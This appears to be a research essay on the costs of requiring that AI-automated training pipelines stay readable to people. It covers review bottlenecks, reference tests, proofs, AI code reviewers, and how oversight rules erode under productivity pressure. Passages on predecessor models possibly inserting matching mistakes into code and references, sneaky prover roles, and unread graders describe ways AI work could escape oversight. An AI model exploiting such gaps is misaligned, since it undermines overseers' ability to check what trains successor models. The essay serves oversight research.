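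Large speedups also often come from a better idea about the problem, which a person can explain. In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, Suwannik (2026) asked Claude Code to improve eleven published algorithms from different fields. Claude Code reported an improvement in every case, usually from a new algorithm or a better way to store the data. In a physics library, the old code was slow because it solved a harder problem than it needed to. Suwannik did not check the code line by line or run it independently, so the size of the gains is uncertain. None of the programs was a training pipeline.

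### Turning lost efficiency into days

A loss of training efficiency is easier to judge as a delay. Let x be the fraction of efficiency that a company gives up. With x = 10%, it gets from 100 units of computing power what it could otherwise get from 90. Suppose also that the efficiency of its methods grows g-fold each year. After t years, the company has the efficiency (1 − x) · g^t relative to where it started, and it catches up with its starting point when this equals 1. Solving for t and converting to days gives:

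delay = 365 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − x)) ÷ ln g

For x = 10%, the delay is about 35 days if efficiency triples each year and 21 days if it grows sixfold. For x = 50%, it is about 230 and 141 days. The delay is shorter when progress is faster because the company makes up the same loss in less time. The growth rates of 3 and 6 are assumptions, and a company would use its own figure. If it counts growth in computing power as well as better methods, its growth rate will be higher and the delay shorter.

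Applied to the gains above, the formula gives:

| Part | Can people read it? | Efficiency at stake | Delay at g = 3 | Delay at g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's scheduling rule | Yes | 0.7% | 2 days | 1 day |
| Tiling rule for Gemini | Probably | 1% | 3 days | 2 days |
| Edited attention code | No | 4.8%, if attention takes up 20% of training time | 17 days | 10 days |
| Learned optimizer at 1.3 billion parameters | No | None, since Muon did better | 0 | 0 |
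| Learned data filter (invented example) | No | 20% | 74 days | 45 days |
| DiscoRL's update rule | No | Unknown for language models | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lion on language models | Yes | Up to 50% | Up to 230 days | Up to 141 days |

A legibility requirement would give up only the gains from parts that people cannot read. The attention row is a rough guess because it assumes that a speedup in running models carries over to training them, and it also assumes a share of training time. The largest gain that doesn't depend on an invented number comes from Lion, which people can read.

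If a ban rules out several parts, their delays add up. Losing both the attention edits and the learned filter would delay the company by about 91 days at g = 3. This assumes that the gains are independent. If a better filter and a better optimizer partly fix the same weakness, the combined delay would be smaller than the sum.

The company could avoid the delay by buying more computing power. Making up for a 10% loss would take 11% more, which would add $11 million to the cost of a $100 million training run. A 50% loss would double the cost. Companies that already use all the chips they can get would have to accept the delay or a weaker model.

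How far a company falls behind depends heavily on whether the loss happens once or every year. Suppose the requirement rules out a fixed set of tricks worth 10%, and all later progress is readable. At g = 3, the company stays 35 days behind. If the requirement instead rules out another 10% every year, the company is 35 days behind after one year and 105 days behind after three, when its efficiency is 73% of what it could have been. If the loss were 50% a year, the company would be almost two years behind after three years.

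If a tenth of each year's progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from parts that people can't read, a company that bans them falls behind by a tenth of a year, or about 37 days, every year, whatever the growth rate. The size of the loss therefore depends on what share of progress comes from unreadable parts, and on whether automated research will increase that share. The results so far are mixed. Learned optimizers have come close to hand-designed ones, and DiscoRL may have surpassed hand-designed methods in games, but search over ordinary programs has also produced good results that people can read.

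A company that excludes an unreadable part can also recover the lost performance later, if someone works out why the part performs well and writes a readable version.

The number x is hard to measure because a gain early in the pipeline may not reach the finished model. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, another paper from November 2026, reports experiments in which researchers pretrained small language models with Muon and AdamW, then trained them further on mathematical questions and answers. Muon always reached the lower pretraining loss. With 2.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the Muon model also did better after the further training, judged by how much it learned and how much it forgot. With larger amounts of data, the AdamW model did better. Both optimizers are readable, but the same thing could happen with a learned part, and a company that looked only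 at pretraining loss would misjudge how much capability it would lose by banning that part.

No one has published a measurement of how much a frontier training pipeline's performance comes from parts that people cannot read. A company could measure this by replacing each unreadable part with the best readable alternative it can find, then training again to see how much more computing power it needs for the same quality. It would have to search as hard for the alternatives as it did for the originals, and replace all the parts together at least once, because their gains may overlap. A full-size test would cost as much as another frontier run. Smaller runs are cheaper but can give the wrong answer. For example, one learned optimizer beat Muon at 124 million parameters but lost to it at 1.3 billion.

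## How much does waiting for human readers slow development?

A legibility requirement would slow a company down even if the readable version of a pipeline performed exactly as well as the unreadable one, because people would have to read the work before anyone used it for training. People's reading speed stays about the same even as agents write faster every few months.

### The limit that a human step sets

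Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the size of the slowdown. Let h be the share of the original development cycle that people spend reading, and let s be the factor by which AI speeds up everything else. If the old cycle took 1 unit of time, the new one takes h + (1 − h) ÷ s, so:

speedup = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Suppose people spend two days of a ten-day development cycle reading, or 20% of the time. If AI does the other eight days of work ten times faster, that work takes 0.8 days and the whole cycle takes 2.8 days, so development is about 3.6 times faster. If reading took only half a day of the original ten (5%), the new cycle would take 1.45 days, a speedup of about 6.9 times. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the speedup could not exceed 5 times in the first case or 20 times in the second.

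This assumes that each finished improvement needs as much reading as before. It may need more, because agents often write longer code for the same result and propose more changes that come to nothing. It may also need less, if the requirement makes the code easier to follow. The table shows the overall speedup when AI does all the other work ten times faster:

| Reading time per finished improvement | Reading was 20% of the cycle | Reading was 5% of the cycle |
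|---|---|---|
| Half as much as before | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Same as before | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| Twice as much | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| Three times | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Five times | 0.9 | 2.9 |

At 0.9, the company would be slower than it was before it had AI. The top row is the best argument for making code readable if people are going to read it anyway. No one has shown that clearer code halves reading time in a training pipeline, but if it did, it would offset some of the delay the requirement causes.

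Amdahl's law also assumes that people who no longer write code spend the time they save on reading. If a company instead has a fixed group of reviewers, a queue can form. For example, if the reviewers can read 100 changes a week and the agents submit 300, then after four weeks 800 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait eight weeks. The company has to add reviewers, have the agents submit fewer changes, or merge changes that nobody has read properly.

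### What happened when firms started writing faster

The largest body of evidence comes from commercial software. Fiona Chen and James Stratton, two Harvard economists, used records from Jellyfish, whose product tracks the work of engineering teams. Because firms adopted AI coding agents at different times, the economists could compare each firm before and after adoption with firms that adopted earlier or later. Their working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its results changed between versions.

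The October 2026 version of Chen and Stratton's study found 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests, but no statistically significant increase in completed software, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Average review time rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that the study measured completed work by the tasks and features that firms closed in tracking systems such as Jira. The study found no change in the size or complexity of those tasks, so firms were not taking on bigger jobs.

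The November revision covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives these changes after firms adopted agents:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait before a reviewer starts | +59.9% |
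| Time in active review | +58.5% |

Chen and Stratton call the gain in resolved issues borderline. The newer data are therefore consistent with a modest increase in finished work, but one much smaller than the increase in code.

Firms wrote 44% more lines of code and resolved 13.7% more issues, or about 27% more code per resolved issue. If reading time grew by roughly the same 27%, the 3.6-fold speedup in the first example would fall to about 3.0.

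Other data suggest a much bigger increase. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and their average pull request was 154% larger, but they completed only 21% more tasks. Taken at face value, these figures imply about four times as much code per task, which is close to the point in the table where AI stops saving time. But a few very large pull requests can raise the average a lot, and teams that use AI heavily may differ from others in many ways.

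*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates from data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers that AI tools together raised coding activity by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. For agents that work alongside a developer in real time, IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases.

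Demirer and colleagues summarise the pattern as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity near zero means that more of one can hardly make up for a lack of the other. Let A be the amount of AI effort and H the amount of human effort, each set to 1 at the start. If both matter equally, which is an assumption made here for illustration, the standard formula with an elasticity of 0.25 is:

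output = (0.5 · A^(−3) + 0.5 · H^(−3))^(−1/3)

With ten times the AI effort and the same human effort, output rises by only 26%. Any further AI effort adds almost nothing.

Human effort here includes testing software, deciding what to build and choosing when to release it, as well as reading code, so review accounts for only some of the gap between code and releases. Chen and Stratton's data are better evidence about reading because they measure review time directly.

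### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

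Developers started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. Their cautious estimate is that AI raised a developer's output about 1.5-fold by April 2026. The raw count of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, so the company hit its target in the tenth month. Developers who were eager to use AI may have changed how they worked in other ways at the same time, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

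Across the whole company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5-fold, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The company kept up mostly by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

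With 21% of 3.1 times as many pull requests receiving comments, there were roughly 1.7 times as many commented reviews as before, from 1.5 times as many reviewers. He et al. also found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. The amount of careful review seems to have depended mainly on the number of reviewers and hardly at all on the amount of code.

If the company had required human comments on the same share of changes as before, it could have merged about 1.7 times its old volume instead of 3.1 times, a reduction of almost half. This is only a rough estimate of how much a reading rule would slow development, because reviewers might have had more time if they had spent less of it on quick approvals, and someone can read a change carefully without commenting on it.

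Changes that did get a human comment also took longer to finish. Before the surge, 90% of them were finished within about 63 hours of the first edit. The time needed to finish 90% peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, even though most other changes no longer joined the queue.

By the usual measures, the company lost little by reading less code. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't support much more than that. The merge rate is hard to interpret because the company changed who approves merges, and developers undo a change only if someone notices a problem. People may also have used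 AI for the safer changes.

Reverts would be even less informative for a training pipeline. If a broken data filter throws out good pages, nothing crashes and no customer complains, so nobody has a reason to undo the change.

Revert rates also depend on which agent wrote the code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents with the same baseline. The odds that developers would undo a change were half the baseline for the best agent and 31% above it for the worst, a wider gap than the one between agents as a group and people. A company could reasonably require people to read less of the code from an agent with a good record. But that record would have to come from checks that can detect the relevant mistakes, and reverts can't detect them in data recipes.

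### Is the delay a loss?

Chan and colleagues provide useful terms for the choice these companies faced. They define oversight of AI research as the extent to which people understand the process and exercise informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. They distinguish oversight and the oversight gap from oversight capacity, the ability to provide oversight, since a company with enough skilled readers may still decide not to use them because of the time or money required.

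When agents write more than people can read, a company can either hold the changes until someone reads them or let the oversight gap widen. The company He and colleagues describe mostly let the gap widen. A legibility requirement would force it to wait if people actually had to read the changes.

Chan and colleagues also list ways AI could narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's, and researchers who no longer write routine code have more time to review. Chan and colleagues concede that researchers may instead spend that time making models more capable, which would create more work to oversee.

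Woodruff, a software writer, argues that the review bottleneck is a working safety control. He reads Chen and Stratton's data as showing that reviewers received many more changes, often of lower quality, and sent the bad ones back. That would explain why finished software grew so little and reported bugs did not increase. On this view, a company should keep the queue but send fewer and smaller changes into it. Another developer's essay, *the final bottleneck*, makes the same recommendation and gives the example of Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers do not already trust.

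The data fit Woodruff's explanation but don't prove it. Finished work would also grow slowly if many of the extra changes were harmless but useless. As he points out, the paper has no data on outages, and firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

If the software is already good enough without review, the delay is a loss, and Chen and Stratton's simulation suggests the loss is large. In the simulation, if review continues at its current pace, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises 341.4%. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) reports that Chen and Stratton expect much of the bottleneck to shrink if AI code improves enough to need less manual review, though their data did not yet show this happening. Demirer and colleagues also expect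 better AI to ease the human bottlenecks, according to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*.

Chan and colleagues note that automation could speed up safety research as well as capabilities research. A rule that every change must wait for a human reader would slow both.

The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of delay. The time a pull request spends in a queue is wasted on either view, because nobody learns anything about it while it waits. The time a reviewer spends working out what the change does can be worthwhile. Both grew by almost 60% in Chen and Stratton's data. A company could shorten the wait without reducing review by assigning a reader before the agent finishes, or by limiting how much an agent may submit at once.

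Tying the pace of development to human understanding gives the company a reason to make its agents write code that people can follow quickly, because clearer work shortens the delay. This is a better argument for the policy than slowness itself, which a compulsory two-week pause would provide just as well as two weeks of review.

Hiring more reviewers would have a limited effect, because new reviewers first have to learn the code. In Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. People usually get to know code by writing and changing it, and Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Review capacity could then fall while the amount of code grows. A company might prevent this by giving each part of the pipeline an owner, as PyTorch plans to do, and by giving new reviewers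 time to learn the code before they have to approve changes.

### From software companies to training runs

AI companies also review code through pull requests, often use the same agents as the firms in these studies, and write a lot of ordinary infrastructure code, so their review queues for that code are probably similar. Experiments on new training methods are different because they also have to wait for chips.

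Suppose an experiment takes three days to run and its code takes one day to read. Reading the code during the run adds no delay, but wastes the reviewer's day if the experiment fails. If the reviewer waits for the result, they read only the successful changes, but each is adopted a day later. Most companies would probably accept that delay if, as with Karpathy's autoresearch agent, few experiments produced changes worth keeping.

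The shortage of chips may also slow development more than the shortage of readers. The 45-fold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic is far larger than the doubling in pace that METR found there, but the two figures cover different periods and measure different things, so they can't be used to work out how much of the gap comes from review. Where chips are the main constraint, a reading rule slows development less than Amdahl's law suggests, because the company would have been waiting for chips anyway.

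However, each change to a pipeline may need more careful reading than an ordinary software change, because flaws are hard to find and remove once they reach a trained model. None of the firms in these studies had to show that reviewers understood what they approved, so reviews under a strict requirement would probably take longer than theirs did.

A large training run has a fixed start date, and all the reading for it has to finish by then. Suppose a final review delays the run by two weeks. By the delay formula used for unreadable parts, this is equivalent to losing about 4% of training efficiency if efficiency triples each year, or 7% if it grows sixfold. The loss would be smaller if researchers worked on the next model in the meantime.

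A two-week review takes up about 8% of a six-month development cycle. If automated research cut the cycle to six weeks and the review still took two, the review would take up a third of it. A company would therefore gain more by skipping the review as the rest of the work got faster.

For training research, the most important unknown is h, the share of the cycle that people now spend reading. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies record how researchers divide their time. A company could then replace the 20% and 5% in the table with its own figure.

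## Can a readable explanation stand in for readable code?

A company could let the predecessor write whatever code performs best and give reviewers a readable explanation of it. This could avoid much of the legibility tax, since the company could keep fast code that nobody can follow. But the company trains the successor with the code, so the explanation only helps if it accurately describes what the code does.

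An explanation is bound to the code if changing one without the other makes something fail. A data recipe that the training program loads is bound in this way, but a comment in the code is not.

### A second model that rewrites the answer

In the prover-verifier game, one model had to both solve problems and make its solutions easy to check, and it lost accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, gave the two jobs to different models. They trained a solver on school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Then they froze the solver and trained a translator, which reads the problem and the solver's rough working and rewrites the working for a smaller verifier model to check.

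Let v′ be the verifier's score for a translation relative to other translations of the same solution. If the translator keeps the solver's answer and v′ is 1.2, it earns 1.2 when that answer is correct and −1.2 when it is wrong. It gets −2 if it changes the answer or its score is average or worse. The translator also trains in a sneaky role, as in the original game.

Kim and Lee report these results on 1,024 test problems:

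| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Solver before training | 9.6% |
| Solver after training | 57.0% |
| Trained solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so adding it lowered the score by about one problem. The ordinary game probably looks worse here than it should. Kim and Lee used small, old models and changed several details of the original method, and they note that their single model could not work through a problem before writing its proof. They give the original experiment's gap as 60% versus 80% accuracy.

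They did not test whether people could check the translations more easily, and one of their samples is not encouraging. In it, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds of training, the translator works out 42, then 126, then writes "Answer: 168" without showing the addition. The sneaky version shows the same two steps and answers 126. Both are short and tidy, and a reader has to do the addition to tell which is right.

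Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even if the reasoning is different. That is fine for maths, because a reader who checks the new proof has checked the answer. But with code, a translator could describe a filter that counts words when the code counts characters, and a reviewer would approve the description. The reviewer would have to trust the translator, much as they have to trust an agent's documentation of its own work.

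A translator could write a plain program instead of prose. The company could then run the plain program and accept the lower speed, or keep the faster original and test it against the plain one.

### A slow version that defines the right answer

A plain program used this way is a reference implementation. An attention kernel, the small program that computes attention on a graphics chip (GPU), can run to hundreds of lines. The calculation for one word looking back at earlier words takes three:

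```python
def attention(q, K, V):
    scores = K @ q / sqrt(len(q))
    weights = exp(scores) / exp(scores).sum()
    return weights @ V
```

Suppose there are two earlier words, q has four numbers, and multiplying K by q gives 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 1 and 0, and the second line turns these into weights of 0.731 and 0.269. If the values in V are 10 and 20, the output is 0.731 × 10 + 0.269 × 20, or about 12.69.

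Fast kernels often use a 16-bit number format, bfloat16. Near this value it can store 12.625, 12.6875 and 12.75 but nothing in between, so a correct kernel will return 12.6875 at best. An exact-match test would reject that result. A test with a tolerance of 0.5% accepts it and still catches a kernel that returns about 11.19 because it doesn't divide by √4.

The tolerance should depend on how much correct code varies. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe a system that Amazon uses to check training code against trusted references. Plumbline runs one training step and compares the resulting gradients g with the reference's:

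error = ‖g − g_ref‖ ÷ ‖g_ref‖

The bars mean the size of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Plumbline measures how much two runs of the same code differ and how much the reference changes in 16-bit arithmetic. It treats the larger figure as noise and allows a difference of up to four times that. In the checks the team examined, steps without a known fault differed by up to 3.44 times the noise, and failing steps with a known fault differed by at least 4.35 times. The gap between the two groups is narrow, and a smaller fault could pass.

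The overall error can also be small when one output is badly wrong. If a kernel returned zero for one of a million equally large outputs, the error would be √(1 ÷ 1,000,000), or 0.1%, well within a 0.5% tolerance. Plumbline therefore checks the worst document separately.

Choosing which inputs to test is the harder problem. Suppose the fast kernel processes text in blocks of 128 tokens and reads the wrong memory whenever the last block isn't full. Tests on 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens would all pass, but the kernel would process a 700-token document incorrectly. Testers could try every length up to 1,024, but not every combination of length, batch size and chip layout.

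Plumbline found 61 problems in three training frameworks across five models in September and October 2026. In 32 of them, training continued with a falling loss. Comparisons with references were the first to detect 29 of those 32. In one case, the loading code swapped the rows and columns of some matrices in a model. The matrices were square, so no size check caught the error. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, then fell, and the run passed its stability checks.

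Nine of the 61 problems appeared only at certain text lengths, and the small comparisons found none of them first. Full runs on realistic data revealed them, mostly when the training crashed, slowed down or produced invalid numbers. A company therefore needs to run some tests on the documents it will train on.

*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared fast code for running models with a more readable library. Its tool could only test the fused attention kernel on random inputs, because it couldn't analyze the code inside. Overall, the tool found 10 of 13 known bugs and eight new ones that developers confirmed.

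### How much speed survives the tests?

In *ForgeTrain* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent writes a new training program for one model and one type of chip, using an established framework as the reference. At first, the program must match the reference bit for bit, and the agent cannot edit the tests. One version that did so ran at about 80% of the reference's speed. After that stage, the agent may reorder the arithmetic as long as training quality stays the same.

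In seven setups, the final programs did 4.7% to 33.2% more useful work on the same chips than the reference. In a separate run for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, AI-written kernels for attention and matrix multiplication added about 6%. These gains were measured on models with at most 16 billion parameters, and a strict readability rule might forbid the code that produced them.

The looser test in the second stage is weaker evidence, because a nearly identical loss doesn't guarantee a nearly identical model. When each program trained a model with 1 billion parameters, the final loss was 1.3227 for the new program and 1.3226 for the reference. But the new program's model scored 22.0% on a reasoning benchmark, against 26.7% for the reference's model, and 54.6% against 58.9% on school maths. It did better on four other benchmarks, and the average gap was under one point. He, Zhu and colleagues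 treat the two programs as interchangeable, and they may be right, since single runs vary.

The reference must also be short enough to read. Megatron-LM, the reference for most of the ForgeTrain models, has 128,275 lines in its main directory. People reasonably trust it because many teams have used it for years, but trusting it is not the same as understanding it.

Plumbline could not check the layers of one new DeepSeek model because no independent implementation existed yet. A company that invents a new kind of layer would have to write its own reference implementation, and a person would have to read it carefully in case the predecessor model had put the same mistake in both the layer and the reference.

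### Is the tested code the code that ran?

A company can ensure that the kernel it runs is the one it tested by storing a fingerprint of the tested file (a short code computed from its contents) and refusing to start a run with any other version. This adds almost no overhead. People relying on the check must trust the launch system, so agents should not be able to edit that system.

Outsiders who don't trust the company need something stronger. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record a fingerprint of the model's weights, its optimizer and its data at every training step. A random sample of steps then runs again to check that each one followed the declared procedure. If 1% of steps are rerun, a single false step escapes 99% of the time, but the chance that 500 all escape is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. (This assumes that each false step fails when it is rerun.)

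The method made training up to 19% slower for a model with 2 billion parameters, which is more than some of the speedups it would protect. It also relies on a hidden program that the trainer must be unable to copy or alter. The method can show that the declared code and data produced a model, but someone still has to read them to know whether they were any good.

### A formula fitted to a network

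Learned components have no readable original to test against. Researchers can instead record a network's inputs and outputs and search for a short formula that gives nearly the same outputs. This technique is called symbolic distillation.

For a learned optimizer, researchers might save a few million examples of gradients and the updates that the network returned, then have a program search for short formulas that reproduce the updates. To measure how much capability the formula gives up, they have to train models with it, because small errors in the updates can add up over a long run or cancel out. Suppose the network needs 100 units of computing power to reach a certain loss and the formula needs 104. Using the formula gives up 3.8% of efficiency, which is a delay of about 13 days if efficiency triples each year.

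The company can run the formula, which makes the explanation the code, and accept the 13 days. Or it can keep the network and lose no performance, but then the formula is only a description, and nothing makes the network follow it. The reader has to trust that the network does nothing important where the two differ.

Differences between a network and the rule fitted to explain it could matter a lot in a data filter. If the rule agrees with the network on 97% of 10 billion pages, it doesn't explain the network's decisions on the other 300 million. Those could be borderline pages where either decision is fine, or they could include most of the pages in one dialect. Reviewers could learn a lot by sampling those pages instead of pages where the rule and the network agree.

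The evidence on fitted rules is old and mostly comes from small problems. *Symbolic Learning to Optimize* (2022) uses a formula to show that one learned optimizer had learned a simple rule. The researchers could therefore shrink the network, and the smaller version performed better. According to *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022), other researchers examined the inner workings of learned optimizers and found familiar techniques such as momentum, which keeps updates moving in their recent direction.

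A formula can even beat the network it came from, as in *Symbolic Distillation for Learned TCP Congestion Control* (2022), where the network decided how fast a computer should send data over the internet. The researchers suspect the formula did well because that problem mostly follows rules. Judging whether a page explains fractions clearly probably doesn't. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) warns that finding formulas for harder tasks starts to resemble writing programs automatically. Fitted rules therefore look more promising for optimizers than for data filters.

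### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof can cover every possible input, while tests cover only the inputs someone tried. In *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), AI agents prove that a GPU kernel gives the same output as a short reference program. Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, verifies every step, so nobody has to trust the agents.

The main example is a matrix multiplication kernel of about 300 lines that is missing a barrier, an instruction that makes each thread wait until the others have finished reading a block of data. Without it, one thread may overwrite data that another still needs. On a particular GPU the timing might always work, so the kernel could pass every test. But the proof fails and shows which two threads collide.

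On benchmark tasks, one AI model proved 10 of 12 basic kernels correct, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five of the more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues also sampled ten kernels from popular software for running language models. LARK verified nine and found a previously unknown timing bug of the same kind in the tenth.

People still have to trust the reference, the description of the GPU's behavior, and the meaning assigned to each instruction. They review the GPU description and the instruction meanings once for each programming language instead of reading every new kernel. The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, so engineers still need tolerance tests for rounding errors. It also treats memory as unlimited, so a kernel could write over unrelated data and still be proved correct. A company worried about sabotage would need a separate check for such writes.

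A proof needs an exact statement of what the code should do, and only some parts of a pipeline have one. Engineers can state that every page appears once per pass, that a resumed run continues from the saved state, or that a filter removes every page under fifty words. TrainVerify, an earlier system cited by Wen, Wang and colleagues, proves that a plan for splitting training across chips matches the single-chip version. Nobody can define as exactly what it means for a page to explain its subject well or for a grader to reward real problem-solving. A proof that no benchmark question appears word for word in the data would not rule out paraphrases.

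For the invented data mixture, a proof could establish that the cryptic script and the readable recipe never differ by more than 0.4 percentage points for any source at any step, but not whether 19% code is a good choice.

The statement can also be wrong or incomplete. Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*, gave an agent a $50 budget and a plain-language description of a data storage system. The agent produced a fast system that lost some updates, because the description left gaps about how operations should interact. A formal specification would have helped only if its author had thought of the problem. The researchers propose that agents assemble specifications from parts people have already reviewed, which would make it harder for an agent to quietly weaken the requirements, but this is mostly a plan so far.

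Proofs reduce the time people spend reading but increase computing costs. In early experiments by Zheng and colleagues, the agent writing proofs used far more tokens than the agent writing code. A company short of skilled readers might be willing to pay for the extra computing.

### AI reviewers that choose what people read

With AI reviewers, by contrast, people still read the real code, but less of it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that checks every internal pull request at OpenAI. More than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive. This shows that the comments were useful, but it doesn't measure how many faults the reviewer missed, because developers can't react to those.

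Trębacz describes a tradeoff in automated code review between precision, the share of comments that are right, and recall, the share of real faults that the reviewer finds. Asking for every possible issue uncovers more faults but produces so many false alarms that the real ones are hard to spot, while asking only for serious bugs means the reviewer misses more. Giving the reviewer the whole codebase, instead of only the changed lines, helped a lot.

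An AI reviewer could help people choose which changes to read. In an invented example, suppose agents submit 300 changes a week, 15 of which contain a serious fault, and people have time to read 100. If they pick at random, they will read about 5 of the faulty changes. If an AI reviewer flags 60 changes, including 12 of the faulty ones, and people read those 60 and a random 40 of the rest, they will read 12.5 faulty changes on average.

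But if the reviewer shares the author's blind spots, its flags may be no better than chance. If only 3 of its 60 flagged changes were faulty, people would again see about 5 faulty ones. This is a concern at OpenAI, where the reviewer and the coding agent were part of the same model. The random sample of unflagged changes would reveal the problem, so a company shouldn't drop it to save time.

Comments also take time to check. Trębacz describes dismissing a comment on her own code, then discovering after an hour of digging that it was right. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) complained about missed issues, and about comments that were wrong because the AI had not considered code outside the pull request. Trębacz also warns that people had begun to treat the AI's approval as proof that code was safe.

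An AI reviewer's comment refers to specific lines, so a reader can check it against the code that will run. But the reader has to trust the AI about everything it didn't flag. AI review reduces the delay from reading code, but the code still has to be readable, because a person who follows a comment to a tangled function has to understand that function.

### Which parts could be exempt?

On this evidence, a company could exempt code from the readability rule when people can state the correct result separately and check the code against it:

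| Part of the pipeline | Could something replace plain code? | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| GPU kernels | Yes | People read a short reference, and proofs or tests cover the lengths and settings of the real run |
| Code that loads data, splits the model across chips, or saves its state | Yes | Its output matches a simple version exactly, or within measured noise where rounding differs |
| Learned optimizers | Sometimes | The company runs a fitted formula and accepts the measured loss |
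| Learned data filters | No | A fitted rule can guide sampling, but it leaves too many decisions unexplained |
| Written filters, mixture weights, graders, evaluations and prompts for synthetic data | No | People must read them directly |

The parts in the last row can't be exempt because they are where the company decides what it wants the successor to learn. If a grader rewards the wrong thing, people usually have no independent correct grader to compare it with, and if they wrote one, they might as well use it instead.

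A company that wants to keep a learned filter or optimizer would need the milder rule, which covers only the code and data behind the network.

The exemptions would preserve most of the gains from faster code, including gains from kernels like the one AlphaEvolve edited. The parts that people must read are mostly short and use little computing time, so writing them plainly should barely slow a training run. People would still have to read them, which could take a long time if a predecessor writes thousands of graders.

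## Would productivity pressure weaken the requirement?

Productivity pressure would probably weaken a legibility requirement that only the company enforces. Suppose a predecessor model writes thousands of graders before each training run, and the company has promised that people will read them. The company can leave that promise in its policy while its staff read a little less each month, and anyone who checked only the policy would not notice.

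### How a rule weakens while it stays on the books

Several things can change without anyone repealing the rule:

| What changes | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading gets thinner | A reviewer who used to spend 40 minutes on a grader spends five | Review time and comments per line |
| Changes get larger | One pull request contains 30 graders instead of one | Lines per approved change |
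| Waivers multiply | Managers grant an "urgent" exception before every training run | The number of exceptions, and how many people reviewed later |
| The scope narrows | A team relabels a data filter as infrastructure | The list of exempt files over time |
| AI approval counts as review | An AI system checks the change and a person clicks "approve" | The share of changes that people question or edit |

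The effects of small changes like these multiply. Suppose that after a year the requirement covers 80% of changes to the pipeline, and managers waive it for 10% of those. People review 70% of the remainder, AI systems review the rest, and the human reviewers carefully read half the lines in each change. People would then carefully read about 25% of the work (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5). If the policy allows waivers and AI reviewers, the company could still truthfully say that every change complied with it.

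Any one of these steps can be sensible, such as PyTorch's planned time limit on waiting for an owner's endorsement. But if the owners are overloaded, most changes could go through without an endorsement.

The scope can also leave out the newest work. In their guidance, American bank regulators expect banks to document and check the models they rely on. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the 2026 revision excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are novel and changing quickly. A similar exception for experimental training methods would exempt the parts of a pipeline that people understand least.

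### Why skipping a review can pay

A team that skips a review gets its result sooner and keeps the whole benefit. If the unread code has a flaw, the effects may appear only after the successor's release, and much of the harm may fall on people outside the company.

In an invented example, skipping a review saves a company $10 million and carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a flaw that does $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million, five times the saving. But if the company would pay for only 10% of the damage, its own expected loss is $5 million. The company then gains $5 million on average by skipping the review, while others lose $45 million.

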